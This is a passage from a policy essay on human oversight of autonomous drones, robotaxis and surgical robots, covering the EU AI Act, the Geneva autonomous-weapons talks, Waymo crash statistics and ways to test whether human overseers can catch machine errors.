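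An earlier agreement was clearer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That agreement has no inspections either, but a nuclear weapon is easy to define and its use is easy to detect. The new understanding could still be useful if it leads officials to define a limit that both countries can monitor.

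### The Geneva talks

A treaty could set such a limit for many countries at once. Talks on one are taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members' review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether it should be binding.

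Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want.

The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. In earlier rounds both argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of new law, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes. Human Rights Watch named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations that year.

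NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. In October, 163 states had supported a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said it "regrets" the outcome and called it a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest.

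Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate". It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and limits on other autonomous systems. Before the conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year negotiating mandate (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, instead called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible.

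A ban on targeting people is the easiest of the proposed bans to verify. Investigators who recovered a drone might find software trained to recognize human figures and permitted to attack them, which would be good evidence that the drone targeted people. However, a state could remove the software before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Bans on weapons that are unpredictable or beyond meaningful control are harder to verify, because no single component would show that a weapon had either trait. Investigators would have to test the weapon in many situations and agree on how much unexpected behavior to allow.

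Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, without the states that object, as others did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Members of the landmine treaty must declare their stockpiles and destroy them by a deadline, so leftover mines can be physical evidence of a breach. An autonomous mode is software and leaves no such stockpile to find. The United States and Russia also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do least to restrain the countries that refused to join it.

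### What Article 14 reaches

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known general rule on human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires designers of "high-risk" systems to make sure that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice malfunctions
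- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

A system that cannot be stopped would clearly fail. The other duties are harder to assess because they concern what a person is able to do. A warning about automation bias on the first page of a manual might count as making a surgeon aware of it, although awareness alone has not been shown to prevent it. Another article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning an untrained temporary worker would breach this requirement, but a company might comply by giving a trained person 43 cars to oversee.

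The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so an investigator could check how often overseers intervened. It does not repeat the European Parliament's 2017 promise that a surgeon keeps the final decision. Article 14 requires that the surgeon be able to stop the robot, but not that the robot wait for the surgeon's approval.

Whether Article 14 applies to a robot depends mainly on which older product law covers it.

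| Robot | Position under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Weapons and other purely military systems | Excluded |
| Self-driving cars | Article 14 does not apply directly; the EU must take it into account in future vehicle rules |
| Civilian drones covered by EU aviation law | As for cars |
| Surgical robots that use AI and need outside certification | Article 14 applies directly |

Article 14 might not cover some of the surgical robots that already cut patients without step-by-step control. The Act defines AI by its ability to infer outputs from the inputs it receives, and the definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules people have written. The Act might therefore not cover a robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan, but it would cover one with a learned policy, such as SRT-H. This makes some sense, because the surgeon can inspect the plan but not the learned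 policy. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices like cars under the Act, so Article 14 would no longer apply directly to surgical robots either.

The EU has postponed these duties, so nobody can breach them yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a manufacturer that violates them could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For cars, Britain's law on automated vehicles instead makes a company answerable for the driving.

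### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules like Article 14 could make matters worse, if the policy scholar Ben Green is right. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example to advise judges or officials. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. In his view, the policies still reassure the public, which helps governments adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to justify or abandon, and they shift blame to the overseer when something goes wrong.

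On Green's account, an ineffective safety rule does harm, beyond wasting effort, because people believe it works. A city that would otherwise reject driverless vans with poor pedestrian detection might approve them because a supervisor with a stop button is assigned to watch them. If she has no camera view, the rule has put dangerous vans on the street that the city would have kept off.

Green's evidence concerns advice to officials, so it does not fully apply to robots. A judge who receives a risk score may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never learn, whereas a surgeon can see a robot cutting in the wrong place and stop it. But a judge usually has more time to think than a driver or a drone operator. Whether people can oversee a system probably depends on the task, so Green's general conclusion is not enough to show whether they can oversee a particular robot.

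Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on human oversight. The agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

### Testing the overseer

The reply to Green is that organizations can measure oversight, just as they measure braking distance. They can measure how long a person spends on each decision, what evidence the person has, and how well the person's vetoes separate wrong actions from right ones. These three measurements would expose most arrangements in which the human's role is only formal.

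| | Armed drone | Robotaxi with remote help | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From the target's appearance on screen to approval | From the car's question to the answer | From the display of the plan to the start of cutting |
| Evidence | Can other operators identify the target from the same video? | Can other agents see the stop arm in the same images? | Can other surgeons spot a misplaced plan on the same screen? |
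| Vetoes | Share of decoys refused in exercises | Share of errors caught in replayed scenes | Share of planted errors caught on a simulator |

Review time is the easiest to record, since the software can log when it shows a recommendation and when the person responds. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds per name, as an Israeli officer said he did, can approve up to 180 names an hour. A minimum time would be easy to evade, because a reviewer could leave each case open while doing something else. The spread of times is more informative than the average, because a reviewer who spends five seconds on each of nine cases and ten minutes on the tenth averages over a minute despite barely looking at most of them.

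To test whether an overseer had the evidence needed to catch an error, investigators can replay exactly what the overseer saw to other trained people, without time pressure. If they cannot identify the error either, the overseer had no real chance of catching it. In Austin, this test would show whether the remote agent who told a Waymo car to ignore a school bus missed a visible stop arm or never received a usable view of it. The first finding would suggest a problem with the agent or the training, and the second a problem with the system.

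For vetoes, the tester needs cases with known answers. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A simple score is:

veto score = share of wrong actions rejected − share of sound actions rejected

The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 70 percent of errors and rejected 2 percent of sound recommendations, would score 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Someone who approves everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin would score 0. A score near zero would be observable evidence that the human veto is empty. For a moving robot, the tester should count a veto as successful only if the machine stops in time.

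Testers need to plant errors because real ones are too rare to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. In that example, the machine made 10 errors in 10,000 recommendations and the reviewer caught 7, which is consistent with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. If the reviewer caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 60 to 79 percent. But adding 100 errors would make errors about 11 times as common, and people are better at noticing things that happen often, so the test would tend to overstate the reviewer's usual catch rate. Testers could spread the planted errors over months, but the result would take longer.

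Nobody should plant a false target in a real attack or a false plan in a real operation, so armies and hospitals would have to test people in exercises and simulators. A fair exercise for drone operators would include jamming, tiredness and simultaneous approval requests from several drones. Otherwise an operator could pass the test and still perform badly in combat. Companies that use remote staff can test them more easily by replaying recorded scenes, and Waymo already grades its agents on correctness. A regulator could ask for those results and check a sample.

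Tests of this kind would meet Green's demand for evidence, but not his demand for public approval. Someone also has to set a pass mark. Catching 70 percent of errors might be enough for a drone that delivers parcels but far too little for one that drops bombs. A lenient pass mark would give a weak safeguard the false credibility that Green warns about. If trained people keep failing a fair test, retraining or blaming them will not make their veto effective, and the regulator would have to stop counting the human as a safeguard when deciding whether to allow the machine.

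## Whether human authority makes outcomes safer, and what could replace it

If a regulator stops counting the human as a safeguard, the machine has to be safe enough on its own. The case against requiring a human decision is that some machines already are, and that a person who could overrule them would do more harm than good. Driverless cars provide the best evidence that machines can be safer, because Waymo's have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

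### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

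| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses peer-reviewed methods and publishes the data, so others can check the results. The human benchmark starts from police-reported crashes in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

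The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. A 95 percent confidence interval would put the reduction between about 85 and 99 percent. For the roughly 183 injury crashes of any severity, the interval is about 79 to 85 percent. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, gave an interval of 87 to 99 percent for the reduction in injury crashes at junctions. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

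The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, tested the claim with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75). They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes (68 to 89). Only three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists, too few to settle the risk to them. Its true rate of cyclist crashes could have been anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

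The two analyses use different estimates of how often people crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the extra weight it gives dense districts probably explains much of the rest. Because its benchmark there is so high, Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90 percent, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

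### Objections to the comparison

Many of Waymo's cars had nobody inside to injure, including 31 of the 64 in the IIHS sample. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint that covers all operators, compared crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 percent of the human drivers'. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95 percent rarer than the human benchmark. This is a good reply, because empty cars cannot explain that difference.

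Companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang had a language model classify crashes using only the companies' narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, automated cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. This helps explain why rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's table, since a car can do little about the driver behind it.

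The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes, and Waymo's biggest gains are at junctions. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Neither point shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider that comparison legitimate too, but harder to make because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

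A comparison with professional drivers would come closer. Hunter College researchers claimed in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but they retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026).

None of these results apply to other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses it voluntarily. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warns that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. Infobae reports Philip Koopman's view that safety dashboards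 can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and minor incidents.

The comparison is between driverless cars that get occasional remote advice and people driving ordinary cars, so it also doesn't test whether supervision helps. To measure the value of a safety driver, researchers would need crash rates for Waymo's cars with and without one. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 police-reportable crashes in supervised Waymo cars, but Waymo does not publish its supervised mileage, so they could not calculate a rate.

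### When a person makes a good machine worse

Laboratory experiments on other tasks have made the missing comparison, measuring people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 of these experiments. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

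When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

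The type of task also mattered. Combinations performed below the comparison level on decisions, where people choose among set options, and above it on average on creative tasks such as writing. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Approving a target or a surgical plan is a decision, so it belongs to the group with losses.

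The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since improved at many tasks, so there should now be more tasks on which involving a person makes the result worse. A 2026 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is consistent with this, since their best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident.

These findings weaken the assumption that a human check can only help. They do not show that robots should operate without one, because average accuracy gives a needless veto the same weight as a cut bile duct, which is much more harmful.

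### What a person can know and refuse

Supporters of human authority argue that people understand things no sensor records. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases this argument on his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

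A trained leader at the scene, with several sources of information, made this error. Ramos himself thinks software that compared those sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident is therefore a reason to give commanders better information, but it is not evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines.

Ramos argues for human judgment because intentions are hard to read in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier weighs behaviour and context to decide which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. The distinction is sensible, but it assumes that the person can see the context, and a drone pilot with a failing video link may have little more information than the software.

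Sometimes another person has the missing context, but it helps only if it reaches the person who decides. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft supporting the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know.

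People can also refuse an order. At My Lai in 1968, where American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. The killers were human too, and a machine would not have killed out of anger or revenge. But a leader who wants a massacre normally needs many people, any of whom may refuse or report it, and would need far fewer with armed drones. The possibility of refusal is a good reason to keep people involved even if they aim no better than machines, provided they know what they are being asked to do.

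Others hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that letting a machine do so may be inherently wrong. But this appeal to dignity also applies to an artillery crew firing at map coordinates, which does not consider its victims as individuals. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, a ban based on dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to say how many they would accept.

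In surgery, the moral question is mostly about consent. A patient can agree to let a robot operate after hearing the risks, and may reasonably prefer the robot if it has a better record. Many patients will still want a particular person to be responsible for the operation and to consider wishes that scans don't show, such as a preference for a less thorough operation with an easier recovery. A person attacked by a drone has not consented, so patients' acceptance of surgical autonomy does not justify autonomy in weapons.

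### Four alternatives to approving each action

People can exercise authority over a robot without approving each action. Each alternative gives the decision to someone else, at another time.

| Alternative | Who decides, and when | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on place, time and target | The commander, company or surgeon, before the robot starts | Mistaken information, or a change inside the limits |
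| Independent certification | Outside examiners, before the robot enters service | Situations that the tests left out |
| Automatic stop | Engineers, when they write the stopping rule | Hazards that the sensors miss, and cases where stopping does harm |
| Incident reports and grounding | A regulator, after things have gone wrong | The first accidents |

#### Limits set in advance

For an armed drone, a commander could set limits as follows:

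1. Choose an area where reconnaissance has found enemy vehicles and no civilians.
2. Set a time limit based on how fast that could change. If civilian traffic is 10 kilometres away and moves at 60 km/h, the area may no longer be clear after ten minutes.
3. Choose a type of target that the drone's sensors can reliably distinguish, such as a particular kind of radar.
4. Program the drone to attack nothing outside those limits and to disarm itself when the time runs out.

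These limits depend on accurate information. In May 1999, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but US intelligence had supplied the wrong coordinates. A limit on where the bomb could strike would not have prevented this, because the bomb hit the coordinates people had set.

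#### Certification instead of control

The robotics professor Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, uses both the Belgrade bombing and the helicopter shootdown as examples in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that pilots under time pressure often cannot exercise meaningful control, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Senior people would first certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Separately, manufacturers and the military would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies its targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. Cummings would also end US weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

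In her view, a Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building already meets this standard. Weapons that hunt moving targets did not meet it, because image recognition failed on unfamiliar views, such as a school bus lying on its side. Recognition software has improved since 2019, but enemies still have good reason to create views that are new to the software.

Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test such systems for every kind of error. Even for a failure they can define, the amount of testing may be prohibitive. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a machine is better than people.

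| Failure | Human rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in a crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles (Waymo's benchmark) | 14 million miles |
| Robotaxi in a fatal crash | 0.022 per million miles (from IIHS data) | 136 million miles |
| Surgical robot injures a bile duct during gallbladder removal | About 3 per 1,000 operations | 1,000 operations |
| Drone attacks the wrong target | Assumed to be 2 per 100 attacks | 150 attacks |

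A company can hardly drive 136 million test miles before launching a robotaxi service, so certification would have to rely partly on simulation, and crash data would have to confirm it later. The drone needs the fewest trials, but its certificate would go out of date fastest, because enemies change their camouflage and the army retrains the software. After a major software update to any of these machines, the old test results might no longer be valid.

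#### Automatic stops

With an automatic stop, engineers decide in advance which readings should halt the machine, and it then halts without human approval. Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets similarly pulls the aircraft up, and CyberKnife's beam stops if a tumour is too far from its predicted position. An automatic stop acts faster than any supervisor, but it depends on the same sensors and software as the rest of the machine. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian did stop, but it moved off again because its software had misclassified the collision.

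#### Reporting and grounding

Incident reporting works only if a regulator has the power and the will to act on the reports. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, and grounded it three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A regulator can detect a problem from crash reports sooner when the harm is common. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 11 every four weeks. If a software update doubled that rate, the regulator would receive about 21 reports in four weeks and could probably detect the change. Serious crashes are much rarer. A year of driving would produce about two at the present rate and five at double the rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The regulator would therefore do better to monitor minor injuries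 and near misses than to wait for deaths.

### One drone, one robotaxi and one surgical robot

A human decision is most useful when the person has time to think, knows something the machine doesn't, and can prevent irreversible harm. These conditions occur at different points for drones, self-driving cars and surgical robots.

When a pilot steers a short-range attack drone by video towards a lorry, the pilot should be the one to choose that target, because the pilot may know from the radio which army is using the lorry and because nobody can undo the strike. The best time to decide is the last moment when the picture is still clear, before jamming cuts the link. After that the pilot can do nothing, so the commander's limits and an automatic stop have to take over. The drone should break off if it loses the lorry, the lorry leaves the approved area, or the time runs out. Independent examiners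 can test beforehand how often the tracker switches to the wrong vehicle. Even with all these measures, the strike could still hit an ambulance that pulls up beside the lorry in the last few seconds.

A person who had to approve each of a robotaxi's manoeuvres would be too slow and would probably have less information about the traffic than the car. Human authority is more useful before the car enters a city and after its first incidents there. Company engineers and outside examiners should decide which streets, speeds and weather the car can handle, and a regulator with full crash and mileage data should be able to take the fleet off the road. Remote agents can still help when a car is stopped and they have a better view or can call the police. If the car hits something that might be a person, it should stay where it is until someone has looked.

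A surgical robot removing a gallbladder can usually wait for approval from the surgeon standing next to it. Surgeons already pause before cutting to confirm that only two structures, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, still run into the gallbladder. The robot could move tissue aside and place its instruments while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it, and then stop for approval before each clip and each cut. If each check took ten seconds, the checks would add perhaps a minute to the operation. The surgeon should check the live image before seeing which structure the robot has selected, because automation bias makes people more likely to accept an answer already on the screen. Approving every small movement would take far longer and could cause approval fatigue before the critical cut.
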